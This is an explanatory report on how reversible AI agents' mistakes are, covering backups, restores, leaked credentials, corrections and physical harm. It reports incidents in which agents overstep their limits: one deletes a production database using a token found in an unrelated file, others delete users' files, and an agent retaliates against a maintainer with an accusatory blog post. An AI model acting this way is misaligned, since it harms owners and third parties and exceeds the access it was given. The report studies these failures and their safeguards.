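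Few frauds offer such good prospects of recovery. Madoff's money had gone largely to customers whose names and withdrawals were in his records, and one of them was rich enough to return billions. When a thief empties an account and moves the money abroad, a trustee has nobody comparable to sue. Much of what Picard recovered came from other investors and from funds that had sent Madoff their clients' money, and some of these investors and funds had believed the profits were theirs.

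### Trades and payments made by an agent

Whether an AI agent's mistaken trade can be cancelled depends more on the market's rules than on the reason for the mistake. If the owner asks for 100 shares and the agent buys 10,000 at the market price, no officer has grounds to cancel the purchase. The owner can sell the extra 9,900 shares but bears any fall in the price. If the agent pays 25% too much for a stock at night, an officer may be able to cancel the trade if somebody reports it in time.

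An agent's error can be harder to reverse when it affects more stocks. A trade in a single $60 stock at night can be cancelled if its price is at least 6% away from the last sale. If the agent makes the same error in 20 such stocks within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, and its owner may have to keep every trade.

Whether a payment can be recovered depends more on what has happened to the recipient. If an agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money, the company will probably have to claim it alongside the other creditors. If the company itself fails, its trustee may take back payments that the agent made correctly. The company's executives could also lose part of their bonuses if an agent records revenue in the wrong year, because Rule 10D-1 applies regardless of who caused an accounting error.

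## What does it take to restore deleted or altered data?

To restore its own data, an organisation needs a good copy from before the mistake and the authority to put that copy back. It isn't taking anything back from anyone, so it doesn't need a recipient's consent or a rule that lets it act without that consent. Exact restoration is also easier for data than for money, because a copy of a file is identical to the file. But the copy has to survive whatever destroyed the original, and a program that can delete the original can often delete the copy too.

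### Kinds of copy

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps in case it loses the original. A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. It is usually stored on the same system as the original, which makes it quick to take and restore. Version history keeps earlier versions of a file as people save new ones. Soft deletion hides deleted data and erases it only after a waiting period.

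Each recovery method helps with some mistakes and not others. Soft deletion can't restore an overwritten paragraph, because nobody deleted the file. A continuously updated second copy, which many companies keep in another data centre, protects against a fire but not against a mistaken deletion, because the deletion reaches the second copy within seconds.

Organisations set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent work they are prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long they are prepared to wait before the system works again.

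Suppose a car rental company takes 10 bookings an hour, day and night, and backs up its database at 2 am. At 4 pm an AI agent deletes the database. The backup is 14 hours old, so 140 bookings are missing from it. Staff spend half an hour finding out what happened. Copying 500 gigabytes back at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly an hour and a half, and checking the result takes another hour. The system is running again at about 7 pm, after staff have written down about 30 more bookings by hand.

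| Backup | Average loss | Largest loss | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 120 bookings | 240 bookings | 3 hours |
| Hourly | 5 bookings | 10 bookings | 3 hours |

More frequent backups reduce the amount of data lost but don't shorten the wait for recovery. To shorten it, the company would need faster storage, a smaller database or a spare system ready to take over.

Altered data is harder to deal with than deleted data, because people take longer to notice the change. Suppose an agent changes the return dates on 50 bookings at 4 pm on Monday, and nobody notices until 4 pm on Thursday. The newest clean copy dates from 2 am on Monday, and the company has taken 860 bookings since. Restoring the whole database would lose those 860 bookings. Staff would do better to load the old copy into a separate database and copy back only the 50 dates.

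The reversal window in this case depends on how long the company keeps its copies. If it keeps seven nightly copies, it will overwrite Monday's clean copy at 2 am the following Monday. After that, every remaining copy will contain the wrong dates.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

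The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Staff had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage.

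The volume held the live database. One request erased the database and its backups in nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Crane quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the short detection lag made no difference because the reversal window was even shorter. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the instruction directly, as the agent did.

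PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the payment processor. He wrote that "every single one of them is doing emergency manual work", Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up in the previous three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

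More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that it had, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back.

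Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which may be why Crane believed that every recent copy was gone. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used to restore the data. Railway mentioned both kinds of backup in a statement to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, but did not specify which it used.

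The outcome was much better than Crane had feared, but PocketOS could not have reversed the deletion itself, because nobody there knew about the surviving copy or could reach it. The recovery depended on the provider being willing to search for the data, and the publicity probably helped.

Crane and Railway disagree about how much the token contributed to the problem. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full control of an account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but its process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to choose. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the staff needed this token to manage domains, probably for the live service, and a token limited to the live environment would presumably still have allowed the agent to delete the volume there.

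Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The delay does not cover commands run inside a database, as another customer soon found. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported that a command had deleted the tables holding a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The thread does not say whether a person or an agent ran it. The customer asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received, but was told that the two cases were "very different scenarios" because the agent had deleted PocketOS's volume, whereas this command had left the volume intact. Railway could not undo individual database commands for customers who had made no backups.

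That answer is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description of backups kept for every customer, since a recent disaster backup should also have contained the tables. Whatever the reason, backups that a provider keeps for its own emergencies may not be available to a customer who loses data. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting it and was trying to rebuild the tables from the log of recent changes.

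### Where other lost data came from

In several other cases, people recovered their data from somewhere the agent could not reach. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys sets of servers from a written description. He had forgotten to supply the file listing what already existed, so the agent built duplicates. When he supplied it, the agent used Terraform to destroy everything on the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he lost two and a half years of records along with the snapshots he relied on as backups. Amazon support restored the data in about a day.

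William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reported in November 2026 that he restored everything from Dropbox's version history. In another case, an agent deleted more than 15,000 family photographs with a command that bypassed the computer's Trash folder. The owner recovered them through iCloud, Apple's online storage, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

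Others had no proper copy and had to rebuild their data from other sources. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to delete temporary files left by agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, where he kept his work. The safeguard passed the test, but a clean-up step then reused the test's variable name and deleted the 700-gigabyte home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from version-control records, his package manager and logs of earlier sessions with agents.

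Those logs can help recover lost files. A developer whose agent had deleted his research notes found that his backup had not run for a month (rikk3rt, in *Show HN*). He wrote a program that searches Claude Code's session logs for the text of any file the agent ever read, edited or wrote. The program cannot find a file that the agent deleted without first opening it.

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* repeats a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that the production company had given an agent access to its server. TV4 blamed human error at the production company, "not AI", and said that the backup had not worked (The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный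 сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*). The agent's part remains unproven, but nobody disputes that the edit is gone. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, which one source estimated would take several hundred days of work.

None of this shows how often restores succeed, because people publicise disasters and narrow escapes but seldom post about a backup that worked the first time.

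### Restoring without destroying later work

The eight cases in which restoring a whole file erased a later edit came from a larger experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, which also tested two ways of avoiding that loss. The researchers used four variants of text files, which differed in their characters and line endings. In each test, an agent edited a file, and then nobody touched it again, a colleague edited a different paragraph, or a colleague edited the same line.

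One way to undo an agent's edit to a file is to restore the whole saved original. Another is to restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and otherwise to stop. A third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. Differences between the original and the agent's version are the agent's work, and differences between the agent's version and the current file are later changes. If the two sets of changes are in different places, a program can remove the agent's changes and keep the later ones.

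| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stops, nothing lost | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stops, nothing lost | Stops, nothing lost |

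All four variants gave the same result in every cell. When the methods stopped, the colleague's work was safe but the agent's mistake was still in the file. The merge therefore repairs the file only when the edits do not overlap. The rental company would have the same problem with its 50 bookings. If the agent moved a return date from 5 June to 6 June and the customer later moved it to 8 June, restoring 5 June would be wrong. A program can detect the conflict, but somebody has to look at the booking to decide what the date should be.

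Waghmare and Sufi ran a similar study on Git, the program most software developers use for version history, and SQLite, a small database. They called six tools like those agents use and tried to undo the effects in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text. Some undo procedures left something behind, and others removed too much.

| Action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save a version (a commit) in Git | Undo the latest commit | Everything measured is restored |
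| Save a commit while merging two lines of work | Undo the latest commit | Files restored, but Git's markers of the unfinished merge are gone |
| Save a commit, after which a colleague saves another | Undo the latest commit | Colleague's commit removed, agent's commit still there |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | Everything measured is restored |
| Create a table that numbers its own rows | Delete the table | An empty internal table remains |
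| Create a table, to which someone adds a row | Delete the table | Database matches its original state, but the new row is gone |
| Change a value in a table | Order the database to roll back | No effect, because the change was already permanent |

The lost merge markers matter because without them Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one, not as a merge of two lines of work. The empty internal table is harmless by comparison, and most owners would accept it. But a check that only compared the database with its original state would fail the case with the empty table and pass the one in which somebody's row had disappeared.

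Simple precautions prevented the worst results. The researchers undid the agent's commit only if it was still the latest one. They also saved the old value before the agent changed it, and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the old value when someone had meanwhile edited a different row, and kept the newer value when someone had edited the same row.

The study is too small and selective to give a failure rate. Waghmare and Sufi chose scenarios to test particular claims about undoing, and a second run with identical results adds little evidence when the software behaves the same way each time. They also made the edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens if a colleague saves a file during a restore. But they found several counterexamples, and one is enough to refute a general claim that a tool's effects can be undone.

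### When having backups counts as a control

Backups work as a corrective control against an agent's mistakes only if they have separate permissions, so that the agent's tokens and passwords cannot delete them. PocketOS's ordinary backups did not meet this condition, nor did Grigorev's snapshots, which Terraform could destroy along with the database. Grigorev has since put deletion protection on his servers and stopped the agent from running Terraform commands, so he now carries out any destructive step himself.

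A backup needs to be stored separately from the original and protected from deletion by the agent. An agent whose token can delete a backup can destroy it even in another country, and a disk failure can destroy a backup that only an administrator can delete. Dropbox and iCloud met both conditions well enough for Baude and for the owner of the photographs, because the agents deleted files on a computer while the older versions stayed on another company's servers.

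The company must also test the restore. Neither the Swedish producers nor the developer with the month-old backup knew that their backups had failed until they needed them. A useful test loads the latest copy onto a separate machine, checks that the records are complete and times the restore. If the rental company had planned for three hours and the test took nine, it would know that it could not meet its target. It might also discover that the copy lacks something essential, such as the encryption key needed to read it. Grigorev now plans to test his restores periodically.

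Finally, it helps to take a copy just before the agent acts. Disk failures are unpredictable, so a nightly copy is on average 12 hours old when one happens. But an agent's deletion reaches the surrounding software as an instruction, so the software can save the data before carrying it out, as some rollback systems for agents do. If the rental company had done this at 4 pm, it would have lost almost no bookings. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme treats an edit as restorable only once the copy is confirmed. When they simulated a failure to save the copy, the scheme treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

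Copying all 500 gigabytes would delay the agent by nearly an hour and a half. A snapshot is much faster because it marks the current state and then stores only what changes. However, it needs the same protection from the agent as any other copy.

People also lose data they never saved. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts in web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, which they tested by a different method, so the browser may not be the only cause. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor disappeared in all three. An agent that closes a tab to tidy up can therefore destroy a user's draft unless the page saves it as the user types.

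A rule for taking copies also has to cover the right data. When asked to explain the PocketOS deletion, the agent replied that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. That may not be the true cause, but a rule that required copies only before changes to live data could fail this way if the agent decided what was live. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every volume deletion, whatever the agent assumes. It does not apply to commands inside a database, so a company that lets an agent run those still needs its own copy.

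## What can be done after information is published or a physical act is carried out?

An organisation can restore deleted data if somebody still has a good copy, but a disclosure is harder to reverse because other people now have the information. If an AI agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, staff can delete the sent message and ask the recipient to do the same, but they can't make the recipient forget what they read. Physical acts, such as breaking someone's arm, are hard to undo because there is no saved earlier state to restore.

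### Why deletion does not undo a disclosure

If an agent puts a confidential file on a public website and staff remove it ten minutes later, a search engine may already have stored the page, an archive may have saved it, and a stranger may have downloaded it. Staff can check the server's log to see which computers fetched the file, but not where the copies went afterwards. Tools that help recover lost work can also make information harder to remove. For example, if a developer deletes a password from a Git project, the earlier versions still contain it.

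Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. Saving a copy beforehand can lower the rating of a file edit, but not of a disclosure. They treat side effects more leniently. If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar and the software emails the guests, they rate only the calendar change, which is easy to reverse, and ignore the email, because otherwise a large share of ordinary actions would count as irreversible. But this could understate the harm if, for example, the meeting were titled "Redundancies" and the guests included the people losing their jobs.

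Agents can also disclose information as a by-product of ordinary work. Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Claude Code : Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail* that on 5 November 2026 a user of Claude Code complained that it had put his personal email address into requests it sent to websites while doing research. Other developers found traces of the same leak in their histories, and the first reports dated from April. The user blamed the leak for the dozens of fraudulent emails he was getting each day, which is hard to prove because spammers obtain addresses in many ways. Anthropic apologised and released a first fix, though tests published on 9 November raised doubts about whether it worked. Even a perfect fix would only stop further leaks, because the websites already have the addresses.

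How much an organisation can repair depends on whether the leaked information can be changed.

| What leaked | What can still be done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A password or a program's access key | Replace it, so that the leaked one stops working | Whatever somebody did with it first |
| An email address or phone number | Change it and tell everyone who uses it | Unwanted messages until then, and the trouble of changing |
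| A trade secret | Ask a court to stop particular people from using it | Competitors' knowledge |
| A medical record | Tell the patient, and perhaps pay compensation | Strangers' knowledge of the illness |
| A false accusation | Publish a correction | The beliefs of people who miss it or don't accept it |

### How quickly people find leaked keys

An access key is a password that programs use, like the token the agent used at PocketOS. Anyone who copies the key a company uses with its cloud provider can act as the company until somebody revokes the key, which means telling the provider to stop accepting it.

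Researchers measure how fast attackers use leaked keys by leaking some on purpose and logging every attempt to use them. In late 2024 the security firm Clutch Security left Amazon cloud keys in many public places. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers tended to use keys on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, within minutes, and keys on PyPI, which distributes Python software, within several hours. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test of a common accident, making a private repository (a project folder with its version history) public. Codatus put a key in each of 75 repositories and made them public for periods ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The repositories went unnoticed for about six minutes.

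Relying on the six-minute reversal window would be unwise, because Codatus tested only 15 repositories for each period and could easily have missed an occasional faster visitor. A developer who closes a repository after three minutes should still replace any key in it.

Some of the people who try leaked keys mean no harm. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys to GitHub, the first attempts came within minutes, but almost all were from a single company. But *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes intruders who found keys in a publicly readable storage folder and had full control of the victim's Amazon account in under ten minutes.

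### How long leaked keys keep working

Owners are much slower to respond to exposed keys. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including cloud providers and payment companies. The keys had been visible for 12 months on average, and some for five years.

The researchers then emailed the owners, suggesting that they both remove the keys from their pages and revoke them, and checked what happened.

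| | Before the warning | Two weeks later | About six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The first count is higher than the second at the start, probably because three of the services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the visible keys but revoked only 26% of the working ones. Removing a key hides it from new visitors, but anyone who copied it earlier or finds it in an archived page can still use it. The number of visible keys rose after six months even though owners kept revoking them, and Demir and colleagues think developers put some back by accident.

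GitGuardian, a security company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that nearly 70% of the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% did a year later. Of those it found in 2025, 77% still worked. Apparently, owners who do not replace a leaked credential soon probably never will.

The usual explanation is that replacing a key can break things. A company may use the same key in a website, a billing program and an old script, and any of these that it forgets to update will stop working. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked credentials alone because they fear an outage. GitGuardian sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in that explanation, but Demir and colleagues also list it as a possible reason, along with owners believing that removing the key was enough. Some of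 the keys may also have been harmless, such as those that only read public data.

Revoking a key does not undo what somebody has already done with it. In 2016, attackers found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code on GitHub and reached the personal data of 57 million people. Uber could replace the key, but it could not replace people's names and phone numbers. The 119 GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 4,270 private repositories, and anyone who had read them would still know their contents after the keys were revoked. An owner therefore also needs to find out whether anyone used the key. When the researchers warned one developer, he first said that his key could only read public code. He then discovered that it had full access, revoked it and checked the change history, where he found no sign of tampering.

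### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code. The file pointed to an archive of the product's source code, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a security researcher noticed the leak quickly, and that developers had copied the code across GitHub within hours. A post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic called the leak human error, and the product's creator said staff had made a mistake in a manual step of the release process. The company said no customer data or credentials were exposed.

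After Claude Code leaked, Anthropic turned to copyright law. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can ask a website to take down copies without first going to court. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the first request disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had published deliberately. Within hours the company narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, and GitHub could restore the others. Anthropic could therefore reverse its mistaken takedowns the same day, but it could not undo the leak.

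Meanwhile a developer in Korea, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, received about 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month later. Anthropic might argue that it is an unauthorised adaptation, but Jenkins doubts that copyright suits the case. US courts have refused copyright for works made entirely by AI, and Anthropic had reportedly used Claude Code to write about 90% of Claude Code.

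Copyright would not have helped with the rest of the disclosure, because it protects a program's text and not its ideas. The files contained dozens of finished but unreleased features, including one that lets Claude Code keep working while its user is away. Competitors who read about these features know what Anthropic was planning, whether or not they kept the code. Anthropic can make that knowledge outdated by changing its plans, but it would have to give up features it had already built.

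### How far a correction undoes a false belief

If the published information is false, the organisation can at least correct it, but people may keep relying on it after they read the correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke or the heat. Naming another cause, such as arson, made this less common, probably because it filled the gap that the correction left in the story.

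A more recent study, *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021), found more encouraging results from the same kind of experiment in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas seeing the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. Many of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

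On average, then, a correction that people read undoes most of the false claim's effect on them. But the researchers showed the correction to their participants, and nobody makes sure that the readers of a blog post see one. Suppose 10,000 people read and believe a false claim, 2,000 of them see the correction, and it convinces 1,500. The correction has repaired 15% of the damage, and a more persuasive one could have repaired at most 20%.

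Reputations are even harder to repair. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson gave people a damaging claim about a political candidate and then corrected it. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim.

In February 2026, an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it in line with a policy requiring human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026).

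Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's 1,100-word post about him appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which he takes as evidence that no person was directing each step. When he wrote, it was unclear whether the agent's operator had told it to retaliate. He spent hours that day publishing a reply, and says the reply has worked "for now". He was unusually well placed to respond, because he already knew how such agents behave and had the time.

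The reply also brought the accusation to people who would never have read an agent's blog. The actuaries' magazine Actuarial Review says that matplotlib "became a global phenomenon". Most of those readers presumably heard his side too. The Decoder reports that he worries about settings such as hiring, where an employer or applicant-screening software might find the attack but not his reply.

One attempt to correct the record also went wrong. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that its reporter had generated with AI and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the whole article, apologised, and at first said only that the story did not meet its standards. Some readers took this to mean the facts of the wider story were wrong. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full article and give the specific reason for the retraction. Withdrawing the whole article removed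 its sound parts too, just as restoring a whole file to remove one bad edit also removes the good ones.

### From a wrong delivery to an injury

Physical mistakes range from trivial to permanent.

| Mistake | Repair | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| A robot leaves a parcel at the wrong house | Collect it and deliver it again | A few hours and the cost of a trip |
| A drone crashes into a window | Replace the glass and the drone | Money, and the use of both until then |
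| A laboratory robot mixes the wrong chemicals | Repeat the experiment | Time and materials, or everything if the sample was the only one |
| A machine breaks someone's arm | Medical care and compensation | Months of pain, and sometimes the full use of the arm |
| A vehicle kills someone | Compensation to the family | A life |

Acts of the same type can differ in seriousness. A misdelivered parcel is a nuisance if it holds shoes but an emergency if it holds insulin. Beyond the first row, nobody restores the earlier state, and the person responsible pays for a replacement or for the harm.

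### Why machines rely on stopping

Since few physical harms can be reversed, engineers concentrate on preventing them and stopping machines in time. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and many factory robots work inside a fence whose gate cuts the power when opened. An emergency stop is a button that a person presses when something has started to go wrong. Machinery standards treat it as a backup to guards and interlocks because it depends on someone noticing the problem.

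A stop helps only if the machine halts before it reaches anyone. For machines with sensors that detect an approaching person, engineers calculate how far away the sensor must be:

minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + a safety allowance

The standard walking speed for this calculation is 1.6 metres a second. If the sensor, controller and brakes together take half a second, a person walks 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensor has to be at least that far from the danger, plus the allowance. If the signal instead goes over the internet to software that takes another second to decide, the distance grows to 2.4 metres. If a remote supervisor needs five seconds to look at a screen and press a button, it is more than 8 metres. This is the same comparison of detection lag with the reversal window, but in fractions of a second. Because every delay adds distance, the stop normally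 sits in simple equipment on the machine itself.

The right way to stop also depends on the machine. Cutting the power is right for a saw. A robot arm holding a heavy part may drop it if it loses power, so it may need to brake before switching off. A drone that cuts its motors falls and may hit someone below, and a chemical reactor that shuts down its cooling pump may overheat. The designer has to decide in advance which state is safe, and the machine has to detect when to enter it.

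### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

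The second movement was a programmed response. After some kinds of collision, Cruise's cars were supposed to pull over, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software had wrongly classified this collision as an impact to the side of the car and did not recognise that a person was under it. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side impact with no one under the car. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

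Remote supervision could hardly have helped, because at the speeds involved the dragging lasted only a few seconds, too short for somebody in an office to see the video, understand it and intervene. The only effective control would have been a rule that kept the car still unless it could tell that nobody was underneath. Cars following that rule would block traffic after minor bumps, but the disruption would be small and temporary.

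Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that it had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash, and its chief executive resigned. The federal agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million, and in a settlement with prosecutors the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The recall could protect other pedestrians, but the woman who was dragged could only be given medical care and a financial settlement.

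### What agents can move in 2026

Cruise's taxi ran specialised driving software, but developers now also connect agents based on language models to equipment. Laboratories have gone furthest. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them. Much like an interlock, a program checked that the equipment could carry out each design before the laboratory ran it. A bad design there would probably waste a plate of chemicals at worst, but the same arrangement with toxic or infectious material would need much stricter checks.

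Robots are at an earlier stage. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, for example, one model plans a task and can search the web, while another moves the robot's arms. Open-source connectors also let a language model send flight commands to drones the same way it edits a file.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment Project Fetch, employees with little robotics experience used Claude to help them program a four-legged robot. At one point they told it to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking a table less than five metres away where another team was working. An organiser who happened to be close enough, and had under five seconds to act, grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

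An agent can cause physical harm without a robot, because many devices are controlled by software that can be changed remotely. The developer who found that his leaked key had full access wrote the firmware, the built-in software, for a radio transmitter that manufacturers around the world use in drones and toys. An intruder with his key, or an agent that came across it on the web page, could have altered the firmware and sent it out as a normal update. The developer could have revoked the key in a minute, but each transmitter that had installed the altered version would have kept it until its owner installed another.

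## How much of what an AI agent does can be undone?

If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, its owner cannot undo it, but most of what agents do is more ordinary, such as reading files and searching the web. Three studies from 2026 help show how much of what agents do is irreversible. Their percentages differ widely because one counts the calls agents make, another the tools people install, and the third the tools developers offer.

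### The calls agents make

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most direct measurement. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. It then had Claude assess each call, along with the instructions and conversation before it. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible call is one that sends an email to a customer.

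With nearly a million calls, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Classification errors matter much more because irreversible calls are so rare. If Claude wrongly flagged one in every 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those false alarms would make up 0.5% of all calls, and the true rate of irreversible calls would be about 0.3%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%. Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with internal data where it could, but privacy limits prevented its staff from reading the customers' calls.

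Claude also could not see the customers' systems, so it could not tell whether a customer had a backup of deleted data or whether a person would review an email after the agent "sent" it. Some actions may not have been real. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

The sample covers one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Programmers keep old versions of their files, so their agents' mistakes are probably easier to undo than most. If only 0.3% of the software calls were irreversible, the rate for everything else would have to be about 1.3%. The overall figure could therefore rise as agents spread to other work, even if no agent became less careful.

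The 0.8% includes calls that a person approved. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of all calls. That estimate is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved.

### The tools people install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package the tools in programs called MCP servers. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool that lists meetings and another that creates them.

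Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, had a language model sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase.

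| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the last few months make up most of the total. The share for the whole period is therefore almost the same as the share at the end.

Downloads are a rough substitute for use because they record installations rather than tool calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a company installs a file server with six reading tools and four editing tools, this adds six perception uses and four action uses, even if its agent then reads a thousand files and edits one. Developers also add a download each time they reinstall a server on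 a new test machine, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

The rise from 27% to 65% is still large enough to show that people increasingly equip agents to change things. It doesn't show how many of the changes can't be undone, because an action tool might just edit a document with a version history. Stein suggests that future studies could classify actions by reversibility.

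For payments, the type of tool is a better indicator of whether an action can be undone. Stein rated payment tools on a scale from viewing invoices, to creating payment requests, to paying through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, to paying directly, for example by blockchain transfer. Direct blockchain payments are usually the hardest to reverse.

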